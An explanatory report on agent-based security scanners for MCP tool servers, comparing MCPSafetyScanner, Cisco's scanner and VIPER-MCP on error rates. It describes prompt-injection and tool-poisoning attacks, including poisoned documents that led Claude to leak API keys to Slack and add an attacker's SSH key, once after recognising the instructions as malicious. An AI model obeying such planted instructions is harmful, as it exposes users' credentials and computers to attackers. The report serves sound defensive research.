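# Automated security auditing of AI tool servers by teams of language-model agents

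## AI tool servers, their weaknesses and how a scanner's accuracy is measured

A tool server is a program that lets an AI assistant act outside the conversation, for example by reading a file or sending a message. Most tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how AI applications discover and call outside tools. Anthropic released MCP in late 2024. The company gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted the standard, according to Tom's Hardware.

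Anyone can publish a tool server, and the public directories that list them do little checking. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) built harmless imitations of malicious servers and submitted them to three large directories, all of which accepted them. The 20 participants in their user study also struggled to tell malicious servers from legitimate ones.

Since April 2025, researchers have tried to automate security checks of tool servers with agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools, see the results and decide what to do next. The agents attack a server, judge what they find and write the security report. The first such system, MCPSafetyScanner, divides this work among hacker, auditor and supervisor agents. Judging how well these systems work requires knowing what can go wrong in a tool server and how researchers count a scanner's mistakes.

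### How a request passes through a tool server

The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor. For each tool server, the host runs a small component called the client, which carries messages between the two. The server can run on the user's own machine or elsewhere on the internet. The model does not communicate with the server directly, because the host mediates every exchange, as Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues explain in *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025). The host also keeps the conversation. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

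Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tools section of the official specification, uses a weather service as its example. The client first asks the server which tools it has. The server returns an entry with the tool's name, a one-line description and the required input format, in this case a city name or zip code. The host gives the model this entry along with the user's request. If the user asks whether to take a coat in New York, the model picks the weather tool because the description fits, and fills in the city. The client sends the call, and the server runs its own code and returns a line of text with the temperature and cloud cover. The model reads that line and writes its answer.

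The model chooses a tool based on its description, normally without access to the server's code. That code runs with whatever privileges the server has. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a server on the user's machine has the same privileges as the client application, which on an ordinary laptop can mean access to the user's documents and login keys.

The specification requires servers to validate every input and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. But the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, a gap that the US National Security Agency (NSA) stresses in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Attackers also don't always need to go through the assistant. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a course from PortSwigger, which makes security-testing software, treats a server that a website exposes like any other web interface, to which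 any program can send requests.

### Code flaws, hostile text and harmful combinations

Many weaknesses in tool servers are ordinary programming mistakes. A tool takes a value from outside, such as a file name, and passes it unchecked to a dangerous operation, such as running a command in the operating system's shell. Security researchers call the dangerous operation a sink, and the route by which the unchecked value gets there a taint path. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, concentrate on three flaws of this type:

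- Command injection: the outside value becomes part of a shell command, and an attacker can word it so that the shell runs a second command of the attacker's choosing. Sun and colleagues found this flaw in bytebot, an open-source program that lets an agent operate a desktop. Its file-writing tool pasted the destination path into a command that ran with administrator rights.
- Path traversal: the value is a file path that leads out of the folder where the tool should stay. The MCP project's own Filesystem server, which it publishes as a reference for other developers, had this flaw until mid-2025. The server compared only the beginning of a path with the name of the allowed folder, so a server confined to a folder called "work" could also open one called "work-private". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives it a severity of 7.3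 out of 10. (A CVE is an identifier in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.)
- Server-side request forgery: the value is a web address, and the server fetches it from its own place in the network. A tool meant for public web pages may then return a page from inside a company, which the attacker could not have reached from outside.

Hostile text can do harm even through a server whose code has no flaws, because a language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in the text it reads. Planting instructions in data, such as a web page or an email, is called prompt injection, and hiding them in a tool's description is called tool poisoning. In an example from Song and colleagues, a search tool's description contains a hidden instruction to read the user's API key (a password for a web service) and send it along with the search. The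 model reads the whole description, but the user sees a simplified one and approves the search without knowing that it will give away the key. Song and colleagues tried tool poisoning and two related attacks on five leading models of 2025, with 30 attempts for each type of attack, and on average about 66% succeeded.

A server can also change its tool descriptions after installation. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server, connected alongside a trusted WhatsApp server, used its tool descriptions to make the client expose the user's messages. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to the hostile one after its second use, so a scanner that read the descriptions only at installation would have missed the attack.

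Some attacks need several tools, none of which is dangerous alone. The developer Simon Willison has named three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) give an example of a combined attack on the project's blog. An attacker writes instructions into the description of a calendar event, and the assistant reads the event through a calendar server, then carries out the instructions with a separate tool that can run code on the user's machine. Reading the calendar is harmless until the user adds the second tool, so the maintainers treat risk as a property of the whole session. An auditor that examines one server at a time can find dangerous combinations within a server but not across servers. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues,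 2026) describes a combination within one server, where a file-writing tool helps an attacker get past the safeguards of a command-running tool.

### A flaw or an intended power

A tool's ability to do damage is not a vulnerability if that ability is part of its purpose. A tool that runs shell commands can delete every file its owner can reach, but so can the shell itself. A file server that edits files is also working as intended. When a developer has stated a limit, however, a tool that can exceed it has a flaw. In the Filesystem case, the tool is meant to open any file inside the allowed folder, so opening one outside it is a flaw.

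Often nobody has stated a limit, and people then disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Tom's Hardware reported on researchers who found that MCP's official software kits let user-controlled input flow into the commands that start local servers, which they called a critical flaw. Anthropic declined to patch the protocol and called the behavior "expected". The reasoning in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* is similar: a malicious local server can already execute any code because the user has started it, and the kits do not try to defend against that. What counts as in scope can also change. One finding that Zha and colleagues had confirmed, in a widely used browser-automation server, was at first considered out of scope, but a later patch fixed the same unsafe handling of file paths.

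Before researchers can score a scanner, they have to decide whether a tool that is powerful by design counts as vulnerable. Sun and colleagues exclude tools designed for privileged operations, so a tool whose purpose is to run arbitrary commands does not count. They say a rival scanner from Cisco raised false alarms because it judged tools by their descriptions, and so labeled legitimately powerful ones unsafe. A warning that a server can delete files may still help someone decide whether to install it, but it gives the developer nothing to fix, so a test that counts only fixable flaws will mark it as an error.

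### Static analysis and dynamic testing

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. To look for code flaws, the analyzer treats every tool input as untrusted and traces where it can go. It raises an alert if an input can reach any of a list of known sinks without first passing through a check that would make it safe. This covers rarely used branches that a tester might never trigger. However, an alert shows only a possible route, and some routes are harmless in practice, for instance because a check that the analyzer does not recognize stops the attack.

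Some dangers also leave no trace in the code. The model or the user decides at run time to use one tool after another. Tools on the same server usually do not call each other, so, as Zha and colleagues point out, a conventional map of which function calls which contains no link between them. The code in a public repository may also differ from the server that people use. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of servers reachable over the internet, attributes this to operators running other versions, wrapping the server in additional software or changing its settings.

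Dynamic testing runs the program and observes what it does with chosen inputs. If a tester asks a server to write a file outside its folder and the file appears there, the flaw is hard to dispute. A proof of concept is the input or sequence of calls meant to show the flaw. A confirmed finding is a reported flaw whose stated effect someone has reproduced by running the attack in isolation. The two are easy to confuse when agents write the reports, because a language model can write a convincing proof of concept that nobody has run.

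Dynamic testing misses vulnerabilities that its inputs fail to trigger. Sun and colleagues observe that dynamic scanners without knowledge of the code often call the wrong tool, or call the right one with values that never reach the sink. A server with 16 tools and several branches in each gives a scanner many chances to make these mistakes. Tool poisoning requires a different check, in which the scanner reads the tool descriptions for hidden instructions or gives them to a model and watches what it does.

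### Four measures of accuracy

Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 servers, of which 50 are vulnerable. It catches 80% of the vulnerable servers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable servers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound servers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of existing flaws that the scanner finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share it fails to find, 10 of 50, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of sound servers that the scanner wrongly flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of the scanner's reports that are correct, 40 of 135, or 30%.

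A false positive rate of 10% sounds tolerable, and yet seven of every ten warnings are wrong. The reason is that sound servers outnumber vulnerable ones by 19 to 1, so a small share of the sound ones outweighs a large share of the vulnerable ones. In general,

precision = (recall × share vulnerable) ÷ (recall × share vulnerable + false positive rate × share sound).

The same scanner would have a precision of 89% if 500 of the 1,000 servers were vulnerable, and only about 7% if 10 were. Researchers often build test sets with a far higher share of vulnerable servers than a directory would contain. Sun and colleagues, for example, used equal numbers of vulnerable and sound servers. If the test servers resemble real ones, the recall and false positive rate from such a test also apply to a directory, but precision would be lower there.

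Precision is easier to measure than recall. Researchers can estimate it by running the scanner on real servers and checking some of its reports by hand. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), researchers checked 41 servers drawn at random from 377 that their scanner had flagged in one directory, and found 4 false alarms, a precision of 90%. With so few checks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. This method can't measure recall, because it leaves out servers that the scanner did not flag. To measure recall, researchers need servers with known flaws, which they usually take from the CVE catalogue. A scanner may do worse on flaws that nobody has found yet.

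A scanner's measured accuracy also depends on what the study counts. Sun and colleagues score whole servers, while Zha and colleagues score individual reports, and one server can produce several reports.

All four figures depend on where the researchers drew the line between a flaw and an intended capability. Suppose that 60 of the 95 false alarms in the example concern servers with a tool that runs commands as its developer intended, and that none of the other servers among the 1,000 has such a tool. If the researchers count these 60 servers as vulnerable, the same scanner output contains 100 of the 110 vulnerable servers and 35 false alarms. Precision rises from 30% to 74%, recall rises from 80% to 91%, and the false positive rate falls from 10% to 4%.

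## MCPSafetyScanner: the hacker, auditor and supervisor agents

In *MCP Safety Audit* (April 2025), Radosevich and Halloran, of the US defense and technology contractor Leidos, connected two language models to ordinary tool servers and led them to compromise their own users' computers. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. In response, the researchers built MCPSafetyScanner, which is meant to show developers such dangers before they release a server.

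### Attacks by direct request

Radosevich and Halloran tried to produce three kinds of harm:

- Malicious code: the assistant adds code to a file that runs whenever the user opens a new terminal window, and the code lets the attacker in.
- Remote access: the assistant adds the attacker's key to the file that lists who may log in over SSH, the standard way to control another computer through a network.
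- Credential theft: the assistant finds API keys and reveals them.

When the researchers typed their requests directly, the models needed only the MCP project's Filesystem server. The attacks did not depend on any flaw in the server's code.

Whether a model refused depended partly on the wording of the request. Llama carried out all three attacks when the request was neutral, sometimes with a remark about security, but refused when the researchers added a word such as "hack" or "steal". Claude was harder to predict. It decoded a request written in octal numbers, recognized the danger and refused, but it carried out a similar plain-text request while noting the risk. It refused another request from a user who claimed to be about to lose a million dollars. When a user brusquely told it not to argue, it added an SSH key and then warned that such keys should come from trusted sources.

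These are individual conversations, and a language model can answer the same request differently each time, so some of the differences may be chance. The evidence about wording is stronger for Llama, where only the phrase changed, than for Claude, whose refused and completed requests also contained different commands.

Halloran later measured refusals more systematically. Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Training*, calls harmful requests that contain no suspicious words "falsely benign" and argues that researchers should collect several answers to each request. Halloran (2026), in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put 115 such requests to five small open models, ten times each. No model refused more than 35% of the time before safety training on similar requests, or more than 47% after it. When Halloran also put examples of good and bad responses into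 the prompt, the best model refused 97% of the time. But the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

An assistant that refused every risky request would be of little use for system administration, because people routinely add SSH keys to their own computers. The prompt is the same whether the owner or an intruder types it. Radosevich and Halloran concede that these direct attacks generally pose little threat, since the attacker needs access to the victim's computer. The risk is greater in a shared office. They conclude that nobody should rely on the model's refusals alone, and that developers should also build protection into the server.

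### The poisoned document

The researchers' other attack, Retrieval-Agent Deception (RADE), is a form of prompt injection that does not require access to the victim's computer. An attacker plants instructions in a publicly available document about a particular subject. The document ends up on a user's computer, and the user adds it to a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. When the user later asks about the subject, the assistant retrieves the planted instructions and may follow them.

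In the first demonstration, the researchers wrote a short text about MCP that presented the theft of API keys as a convenient feature of the Filesystem server. Claude stored the text in a Chroma vector database through the Chroma server. The user then asked Claude to look up MCP in the database. Claude took the text to describe a security monitoring feature and set out to do that feature's job itself. It used the Everything server, a test server for developers, to read the environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts. It found keys for OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and posted them to the company's chat through the Slack server. In the second demonstration, a similar text led Claude to add the attacker's SSH key through the Filesystem server, which gave the attacker immediate access.

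Both demonstrations depended on the user's prompt, which asked what the database contained about MCP and told Claude to "go ahead and perform any returned actions". This gave Claude permission to act on whatever it found, so the demonstrations do not show how often it would have obeyed the text without that permission. The credential theft also depended on the researchers' configuration, which gave the Everything server several API keys that a test server has no obvious need for.

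In *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran removed the requirement that the user download the poisoned file. He put the instructions at the bottom of a web page with a recipe for vegan black bean chili. The user asked Claude to add the page to a vector database, and Claude fetched it through a browser server. A later query about MCP triggered the attack. Halloran showed two versions, both using the Filesystem server to give the attacker access. In one, Claude recognized that the instructions were malicious but followed them anyway.

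RADE is difficult for a security scanner because the damage comes from a sequence of ordinary steps on several servers. Chroma returns a stored passage, the Everything server lists its settings, and Slack posts a message.

### From a configuration file to a report

A developer or user gives MCPSafetyScanner a configuration file, such as the one where Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, lists its tool servers. The file contains the command that starts each server and the server's settings, which can include the folders it may open and the keys it needs for web services. Because one file can list several servers, the scanner can examine a user's whole setup at once.

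The hacker agent runs first and asks the servers for their tools, resources and prompts. In MCP, resources are data that a server makes available to the model, and prompts are ready-made messages and workflows for the user. The hacker then works out how an attacker could misuse these features. It passes on its results in sets of four: a tool, a resource, a prompt and the suspected vulnerability.

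For each set, the auditor agent searches for similar vulnerabilities on the web, the research archive arXiv and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. It then works out how to fix the problem and adds general good practice. Searching lets the auditor find flaws that became public after the model was trained.

The supervisor agent merges the vulnerabilities and proposed fixes it receives into the report. One of the two sample reports in the paper's appendix opens with a statement that it is a synthesis of the team members' analyses.

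All three agents run on an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers built them with Agno, a Python framework for agents. They did not train a separate model for any role, so the agents differ in their tasks and the information they can access. No stage includes reading the servers' source code.

It is less clear whether the hacker carries out the attacks it proposes. Radosevich and Halloran write that the agents probe the environment and the actions that a server makes possible, and Sun and colleagues class the scanner with tools that test running servers. But the attacks in the sample reports are only proofs of concept, with no server responses to confirm that they work.

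### One finding through all three roles

The SSH attack appears in both the paper's summary table and the first sample report. The appendix contains finished reports, so readers must partly infer each agent's contribution from its role.

The hacker starts from the Filesystem server's ten tools, which include tools for listing folders, reading files and editing them. It can identify an attack from the tools' names and descriptions alone. Anyone who controls the assistant can have it add a key to the file of authorized SSH keys. The hacker passes on the name of the tool and the risk of unauthorized access.

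The auditor looks for similar cases. Adding a key is a well-known way for intruders to keep access to a computer, so a web search will easily find examples and standard advice. The report makes two such recommendations, which are to set the file's permissions so that only its owner can read or change it and to check the file regularly for unfamiliar keys.

The supervisor then lists the SSH attack twice in the report, once as an example under unauthorized file access and once as its own entry, with different advice. The summary table reduces both to one line, with strict permissions on the key file as the remedy.

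Strict file permissions would not have stopped the attack. The server runs with the user's own privileges, so it can edit the file even when permissions keep out other accounts on the same computer. Claude recommended these permissions in the conversation where it had just added an SSH key, and offered to set them, but the attacker's key would have kept working. Regular checks would eventually reveal the key, perhaps after the attacker had used it.

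A better defense is to deny the server access to the file. The researchers let the Filesystem server open the user's entire home folder, which normally includes the SSH settings. If the user had allowed only a work folder, the server should have refused to touch the key file. The second sample report gives similar advice, recommending restrictions on the folders in which the editing tools can operate, but in an entry about malicious code that does not mention SSH keys.

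In the SSH finding, the server used an intended capability to edit a file inside a folder the user had opened to it. The finding is therefore more useful as a warning to users than as help for developers. In the *MCPSafetyScanner* README, Radosevich and Halloran give both groups more precise advice than the sample reports do. They advise developers to screen for SSH key files and users to be careful about which paths they provide.

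### Two scans of the same servers

The two sample reports come from scans of the same four servers, and yet their contents differ.

| Danger | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in startup files | Yes | Yes |
| Attacker's SSH key | Yes, twice | No |
| Secrets in environment variables | Yes | Yes |
| Rogue or hidden folders | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse of Slack | No | Yes |
| Bogus collections in Chroma | No | Yes |
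| General file-permission problems | Yes | No |

The paper's summary table combines the results of two scans and lists four dangers: malicious code, SSH keys, environment variables and Slack. Each scan found three of the four. Radosevich and Halloran attribute such differences to randomness in the agents and suggest that more scans may catch more vulnerabilities. Each scan takes less than a minute, so repeating them is quick. But each new scan can also add false alarms, and two scans are too few to show how quickly vulnerabilities or false alarms accumulate.

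Neither report describes RADE, though both include several of its components, such as reading environment variables and posting to Slack. The second report also includes a warning that someone could hide malicious content in Chroma, but no entry explains that a retrieved document could lead the assistant to use these tools in sequence. The scanner examined all four servers together, so it had the information it needed to propose that sequence.

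Some of the proposed attacks would probably fail because they write outside the home folder, the only folder that the researchers' configuration opened to the Filesystem server. An example in the first report puts a malicious script in a system folder, and one in the second report alters a system startup file. An agent would have discovered the problem if it had called the server's tool for listing accessible folders or tried the attacks in a test environment.

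The reports' most useful recommendation for a developer concerns the Everything server's tool that prints environment variables. The second report recommends restricting access to the variables and removing sensitive information from the output, which a developer can do in the code of that one tool. The first report recommends not storing secrets in environment variables at all, which is harder to follow because the researchers' own configuration gives the Slack server its access token this way. The first report also recommends "least privilege", the principle that a program should receive only the access it needs. Here, that would mean giving the Everything server no API keys, but the report does not state this.

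Much of the remaining advice would fit almost any software. The second report ends by recommending role-based access control, regular audits, logging, penetration testing and secure coding practices. None of these recommendations specifies a function to change or a check to add. The reports also suggest Linux monitoring tools, although the researchers ran the scans on a MacBook.

### The original evidence

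The paper's evidence consists of these two reports. Radosevich and Halloran scanned the Filesystem, Slack, Everything and Chroma servers together, which have 35 tools in total. Each scan took less than a minute. The researchers call the scanner accurate because the first report includes the kinds of exploits they had already demonstrated: malicious code, remote access and credential theft.

This shows that the agents can find dangers that human researchers had also noticed. Radosevich and Halloran could not calculate a false positive rate because they did not include servers known to be sound. They also could not calculate a miss rate because they had no independent list of flaws in the four servers. They did not compare the scanner with another tool, or with a single request to GPT-4o to list the dangers of the same 35 tools.

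The most serious gap in the testing is the lack of sound servers. The hacker agent reasons from the features a server offers, and a carefully written file server offers much the same features as a careless one. If both receive the warning that an attacker could edit important files, readers can't use it to judge the quality of either server's code. A fair test would include pairs of servers with the same tools, where only one server in each pair has a flaw, and measure whether the reports differ.

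When the researchers published their scans, the Filesystem server still had the faulty path check that the MCP project fixed in mid-2025. The first sample report mentions "directory traversal", another name for path traversal. But its example is a request to a website, which has nothing to do with the Filesystem server, and its proposed fix is to validate inputs properly. A lenient scorer might count this entry as a hit, even though a developer who read it would not have learned which tool was at fault or what was wrong with the check.

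Other papers have nevertheless repeated the claim of accuracy. *MCPGuard* (2025) credits the scanner with "validated accuracy" in identifying exploits, and *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes its detection of known vulnerabilities as accurate. The second description is closer to the evidence, if "known" means known to the researchers who ran the scans. Sun and colleagues later tested the scanner on servers with and without vulnerabilities and measured a false positive rate of 43.1% and a miss rate of 63.8%.

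### What the agents do not check

In the design that Radosevich and Halloran describe, the auditor looks for vulnerabilities similar to those the hacker found and for ways to fix them, and the supervisor consolidates the results. Despite their titles, neither agent has the task of rejecting a finding. Information moves only from hacker to auditor to supervisor, so the agents do not debate findings, and the auditor does not send doubtful ones back.

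The auditor's search could make a weak finding look stronger. Suppose the hacker proposes that an attacker could use a certain tool to overwrite a system file. The auditor will find many real cases of such attacks, together with established countermeasures. Those cases prove that this kind of attack exists, but whether it works on this server depends on the server's code and settings, which a web search does not reveal. The finished entry combines a plausible scenario with real background knowledge, so a reader can easily mistake it for confirmation that the server is vulnerable.

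The sample reports contain errors that a reviewer should have caught. One report lists the SSH attack twice, and some examples target folders that the server is not allowed to open. The supervisor could have removed the duplicate by comparing the entries, but it would have needed the server's configuration or a test run to tell that the folders were off limits. All three agents also use the same model, so the supervisor might miss the same errors as the other two.

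Separating the roles lets the hacker concentrate on possible attacks without having to propose fixes, and lets the auditor search separately for each finding. Radosevich and Halloran did not test a single-agent version, so their results cannot show whether the separation improved the reports.

### The code after publication

The researchers released the code on GitHub, where others can copy and develop it. One copy contains the original README, three recorded changes and no packaged releases. This is only weak evidence about how much the scanner has developed since, because a copy does not automatically receive later changes to the original.

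Halloran has since turned to getting the language model itself to refuse harmful requests. In his 2026 paper, he still describes the scanner as a tool whose agents work out which attacks someone might attempt, but he notes that such scanners are external to the model.

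## How MCPSafetyScanner did in a test on 260 servers

Radosevich and Halloran had tested MCPSafetyScanner only on servers they had already used in attacks. In May 2026, Sun and colleagues published a test that also included servers without vulnerabilities, so they could count false alarms. They had an interest in the result, because the test compared existing tools with their own system, VIPER-MCP, which analyzes a server's code and then attacks the server through an agent.

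### The servers and the scores

Half of the 260 servers were vulnerable. VIPER-MCP had discovered the flaws in 67 of these, and the flaws in the other 63 came from public CVE entries. Two experts checked the remaining 130 servers, which had no known taint-style flaws. Such flaws let unchecked outside input reach a dangerous operation.

The third system was an open-source scanner from Cisco, the network equipment company. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. MCPSafetyScanner originally ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much weaker model, so its errors in this test can't be attributed to an outdated model.

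| Scanner | Vulnerable servers caught | Vulnerable servers missed | Miss rate | Sound servers passed | Sound servers wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 | 83 | 63.8% | 74 | 56 | 43.1% |
| Cisco's scanner | 35 | 95 | 73.1% | 98 | 32 | 24.6% |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 10 | 7.7% | 130 | 0 | 0% |

Sun and colleagues attribute MCPSafetyScanner's false alarms to how it writes reports. It often treated a harmless ability, such as access to files or processes, as a sign of compromise. The sample reports from 2025 have the same weakness, since they base most of the dangers they list on what a tool can do.

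They attribute the misses to the scanner not examining the servers' code. A flaw may lie several steps inside the program, where nothing in the tool's name or description points to it. For example, VIPER-MCP found a flaw in a tool that fetches a project's messages from a web address. The server uses the project number in that address as part of a file path, so an attacker who replaces the number with a path can read other files. A tester who sees only a tool for reading messages has little reason to try this.

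Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison does not test them. The second also assumes that MCPSafetyScanner actually attacks the servers, which is unclear from its creators' paper. If the hacker agent mostly reasons from the list of tools, it would miss the same flaws without calling the wrong tool.

Sun and colleagues attribute both the Cisco scanner's misses and its false alarms to its reliance on tool descriptions, which do not show how the code handles a value. VIPER-MCP raised an alarm only when it had evidence that input from its attack had reached a dangerous function. Its 10 misses involved kinds of flaws it does not look for, such as SQL injection, in which an outside value changes a database query.

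### What a warning was worth

Sun and colleagues report each scanner's two error rates but do not examine whether the servers it flagged were more likely to be vulnerable than those it did not flag. Their counts are enough to calculate this.

MCPSafetyScanner flagged 36.2% of the 130 vulnerable servers and 43.1% of the 130 sound ones, whereas a useful scanner would flag vulnerable servers more often. The difference of 7 percentage points is within sampling error. The 95% confidence interval runs from flagging vulnerable servers 19 points less often than sound ones to flagging them 5 points more often. The test therefore does not show that the scanner is worse than chance, but it gives no evidence that it is better. Even if the scanner did flag vulnerable servers 5 points more often, a warning would be only weak evidence that a server was vulnerable.

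If these rates held in a directory of 1,000 servers, 50 of them vulnerable, MCPSafetyScanner would flag about 427 servers, and about 18 of those would be vulnerable. A random selection of 427 servers would contain about 21 vulnerable ones on average.

Cisco's scanner did no better by this measure. It flagged 26.9% of the vulnerable servers and 24.6% of the sound ones, a difference of 2 points, with an interval from −8 to +13. Its false positive rate was lower mostly because it flagged fewer servers of both kinds.

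Repeating the scans, as Radosevich and Halloran suggest, would catch more flaws, but a warning would probably still not distinguish vulnerable servers from sound ones. If a user scanned each server twice and counted a warning from either scan, MCPSafetyScanner would flag 59% of the vulnerable servers and 68% of the sound ones, assuming the two results were independent.

VIPER-MCP's warnings were clearly informative, but raising no false alarms on 130 servers does not prove that its false positive rate is zero. If the true rate were 2.3%, VIPER-MCP would still raise no false alarms in a sample of this size about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would flag about 22 sound servers in the directory of 1,000, along with 46 vulnerable ones, so about a third of its warnings would be wrong.

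### Turning a report into a yes or no

MCPSafetyScanner writes a free-text report without a yes-or-no verdict. The test required one, so the result depends on the rule for converting reports into verdicts. Both sample reports list several dangers, so a rule that counted any listed danger as a yes would probably flag almost every server. A rule that required a specific flaw in a specific tool would flag very few. In the test, the scanner flagged 103 of 260 servers. A stricter or looser rule would have changed both error rates and might have separated the two groups better.

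Flagging a vulnerable server also does not guarantee that the report described the right flaw. A scanner that flagged 43.1% of all servers regardless of their code would be credited with 56 of the 130 vulnerable ones, more than the 47 that MCPSafetyScanner caught. Developers need the report to name the faulty tool and the input that the code fails to check, and a count of flagged servers doesn't show whether it does.

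The test's definition of a sound server also put MCPSafetyScanner at a disadvantage, because warnings about intended powers were scored as errors. On a file server whose path check works correctly, the warning about SSH keys would count as a false alarm. A warning about a tool that prints secret keys could also count as one, because exposing secrets this way is not a taint-style flaw. Some of the 56 false alarms may therefore have been reasonable warnings.

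This is a good defense of the false positive rate, but not of the miss rate. It also doesn't explain why MCPSafetyScanner flagged the vulnerable servers no more often than the sound ones. A taint-style flaw requires a dangerous operation, so nearly all of the vulnerable servers must have had tools that run commands, open files or fetch web addresses. A scanner that simply reacted to powerful tools should have flagged them more often, unless the sound servers had equally powerful tools.

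Cisco has stronger grounds to object to the choice of flaws. According to its documentation, Cisco's *MCP Scanner* combines pattern-matching rules, a language-model judge and a Cisco detection service "to detect malicious MCP tools". A malicious tool is one whose author intends harm, but Sun and colleagues tested for programming mistakes, which honest developers often make. Their results are a fair warning to anyone who uses the scanner to look for such mistakes, but little evidence of how well it detects malicious tools, which is its main job.

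### Servers that the winner had chosen

VIPER-MCP had already succeeded on 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers before the comparison. A system can usually find the same flaw again, so its score on the other 63 servers, which had public CVEs, is more informative. Sun and colleagues attribute its 10 misses to kinds of flaws that VIPER-MCP does not look for. It is unlikely to have discovered such flaws itself, so all 10 misses were probably among those 63 servers. If so, it missed 15.9% of them, about twice the published miss rate of 7.7% for all 130. With so few servers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 27%.

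The selection may also have made the other two scanners look worse. Nobody had reported the 67 flaws before VIPER-MCP found them, so they may be harder to notice from outside than those in the CVE catalogue. The published totals do not separate the two groups, but they limit how much the selection can explain. MCPSafetyScanner's warnings would be demonstrably better than chance on the 63 CVE servers only if it caught at least 37 of them, and therefore at most 10 of the other 67. Its catch rate would then be about four times as high on the CVE servers as on the others, which is possible but would require a very large selection effect.

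VIPER-MCP's perfect score on sound servers is also partly due to how it works. If one of its attacks had reached a dangerous function on a server the experts had labeled sound, Sun and colleagues would have had good reason to call this a new vulnerability and move the server to the vulnerable group. MCPSafetyScanner's warnings came without such evidence, so there were no similar grounds for changing the experts' label.

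A fairer test could use the CVE entries to compare the version of each server before a developer fixed the flaw with the version after. A scanner would get credit only if it reported the flaw in the old version and not in the new one. Warnings about intended powers would earn no credit because they would appear for both versions, and the choice of servers would not depend on any scanner's earlier discoveries.

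### Other tests of scanners

Sun and colleagues' comparison appears to be the only published test of MCPSafetyScanner's error rates. *MCPGuard*, which described the scanner as accurate, came out in October 2025, seven months before that comparison.

Other researchers have compared scanners without including MCPSafetyScanner. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested mcp-scan, from the security company Invariant Labs, and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard on 120 generated malicious servers, 10 for each of 12 kinds of attack. Both scanners had limited success. Zha and colleagues cite MCPSafetyScanner but did not include it among the four methods they compared with their own system. They required each scanner to work from saved copies of the code and give separate findings for each tool. MCPSafetyScanner would not have qualified, because it connects to running servers and writes free text. Its format makes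 it hard to test, which may be one reason so few people have tested it.

Zha and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner in a mode that reads the source code and checks whether each tool does what its description says. It produced only two reports on 100 servers in which they confirmed more than 100 flaws by other means. Both reports were wrong. One was about a harmless use of an API key, and the other was about code that did not belong to any tool the server offered.

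A test in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) comes closer to the scanner's stated purpose, because it used servers that someone had deliberately tampered with. Over about 1,900 sessions, Cisco's scanner had a recall of 15.9% and a false positive rate of 16.3%. It saw only the list of tools that each server presented, so it missed reworded hidden instructions and changes made only to the code. These researchers, too, compared the scanner with their own detectors. The task was different from the one on the 260 servers, but the scanner again flagged bad servers about as often as good ones.

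False alarms are also common when scanners examine servers from public sources. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) checked a sample of alerts from existing scanners by hand and found fewer than half were correct. MCPSafetyScanner's precision on the 260 servers was similar, at 46%, but half of those servers were vulnerable, which raises precision. In the directory with 50 vulnerable servers among 1,000, its precision would be about 4%.

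## VIPER-MCP: code analysis followed by attacks through an agent

VIPER-MCP missed far fewer vulnerable servers than the other two scanners in the test on 260 servers. Unlike MCPSafetyScanner, it reads a server's source code before it attacks, and it records what happens inside the server during the attack.

Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot call the server directly and can only influence text that an AI assistant reads, for example by typing into a chat or writing a document that the assistant processes. Every attack therefore has to pass through a language model, which chooses the tool and fills in its inputs. Even a flaw that is obvious in the code can be hard to reach, because the model may pick another tool or alter the attacker's value.

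### Tying each taint path to a tool

The first phase uses CodeQL, GitHub's engine for querying source code. In the first pass, CodeQL looks for taint paths with queries that Sun and colleagues wrote for command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery. Their list of sinks covers 93 functions in JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 in Python. CodeQL raises an alert for each path that lacks a recognized safety check.

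An alert gives the file and the lines where the value enters and where it reaches the sink. That is enough for a developer reading the code, but an attacker who must go through an assistant also needs to know which tool to ask for, because one file may define many tools and the assistant chooses among them by their names and descriptions. In bytebot, the desktop-control program with the flawed file-writing tool, 16 tools have overlapping purposes. A loosely worded request to save a file could lead the assistant to a similar tool whose code is sound.

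The second pass supplies this link by listing every function in the program with its first and last line, then finding the smallest function that encloses the start of each taint path. It uses that function to identify the tool's handler, the code that runs when a model calls the tool. Further queries retrace the flow and record the names of the functions at both ends. These queries reuse the first pass's tracking rules and would repeat any mistake in them, though Sun and colleagues describe this step as independent confirmation.

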